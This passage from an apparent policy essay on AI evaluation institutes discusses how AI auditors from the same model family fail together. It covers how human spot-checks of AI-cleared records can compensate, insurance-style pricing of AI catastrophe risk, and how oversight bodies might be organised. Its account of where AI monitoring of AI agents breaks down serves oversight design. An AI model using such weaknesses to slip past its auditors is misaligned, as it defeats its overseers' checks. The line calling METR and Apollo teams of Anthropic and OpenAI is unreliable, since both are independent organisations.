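| 0.5 | 120 |
| 1 (identical) | 200 |

If the correlation is 1, the auditor adds nothing. Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little, because *n* of them are equivalent to only *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, nine auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of auditors is equivalent to more than two.

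Ghanem and Al-Bander also model an internal audit of an AI agent that uses a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs. The modeled audit catches only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on their assumptions, including that auditors from the same family have 90% of their failures in common, so it isn't a measurement of real audits.

Using a competitor's model as the auditor would help, but perhaps not much. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes. They acknowledge that even reviewers with no shared parts can fail on the same difficult cases. Evaluators should therefore read a random sample of the records themselves. If they check 300 randomly chosen records that the AI auditor cleared and find no problems, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared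 records have problems. To detect rarer problems, they would have to read far more.

### Catastrophes and scarce experts

An institute can test only parts of the argument that a disaster is unlikely, such as a claim about monitoring, because it cannot run a trial in which half the world gets a dangerous model. Someone still has to judge how well the parts together support the conclusion.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. The American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical attacks, and Carpenter wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. If one insurer puts the yearly chance of a $100 billion AI accident at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 20, their expected annual losses are $100 million and $5 billion. The insurers would have to explain why they differ, and the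 institute could test their reasons, though neither estimate is evidence that the accident will happen.

Medicine could also draw on thousands of doctors and statisticians. Anthropic's METR team and OpenAI's Apollo team have six people each, and the budget above assumes 30 such evaluators. The capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). An institute could train newcomers on trials of deployed tools, for which medicine and education already have plenty of experienced researchers. It would probably have to recruit many of its frontier evaluators from developers and accept that some will go back.

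### One institute or several

One central institute could apply the same test to every developer, as METR tried to do when it assessed risks at four companies in one exercise. It could spread the cost of security, keep scarce experts together and bargain with developers that might otherwise play evaluators off against one another. A single law could give it a right of access and funding from a levy. But if it made a mistake or became too friendly with the industry, nobody else would have the evidence to correct it. Congress or a minister could also close it with one decision.

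Several institutes could specialise, and their disagreements would warn readers when a conclusion depended on judgement. The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to admit several organisations and let them report where they disagree with the company's own staff. The Tamiflu dispute became more informative once rival teams could analyse the same trials. However, competing institutes would duplicate expensive work, and if developers could choose among them, they might favour the most lenient.

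Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the PCAOB that would hold auditors to government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation. This body could also collect the levy, assign evaluators and repeat some of their work, while separate organisations did the assessments. That would combine Gujarat's arrangement with the variety the Forum wants, and it is the design best supported by the evidence from other fields. It would still need enough competent evaluators for the central body to have a real choice, and in late 2026 there may be only a handful.
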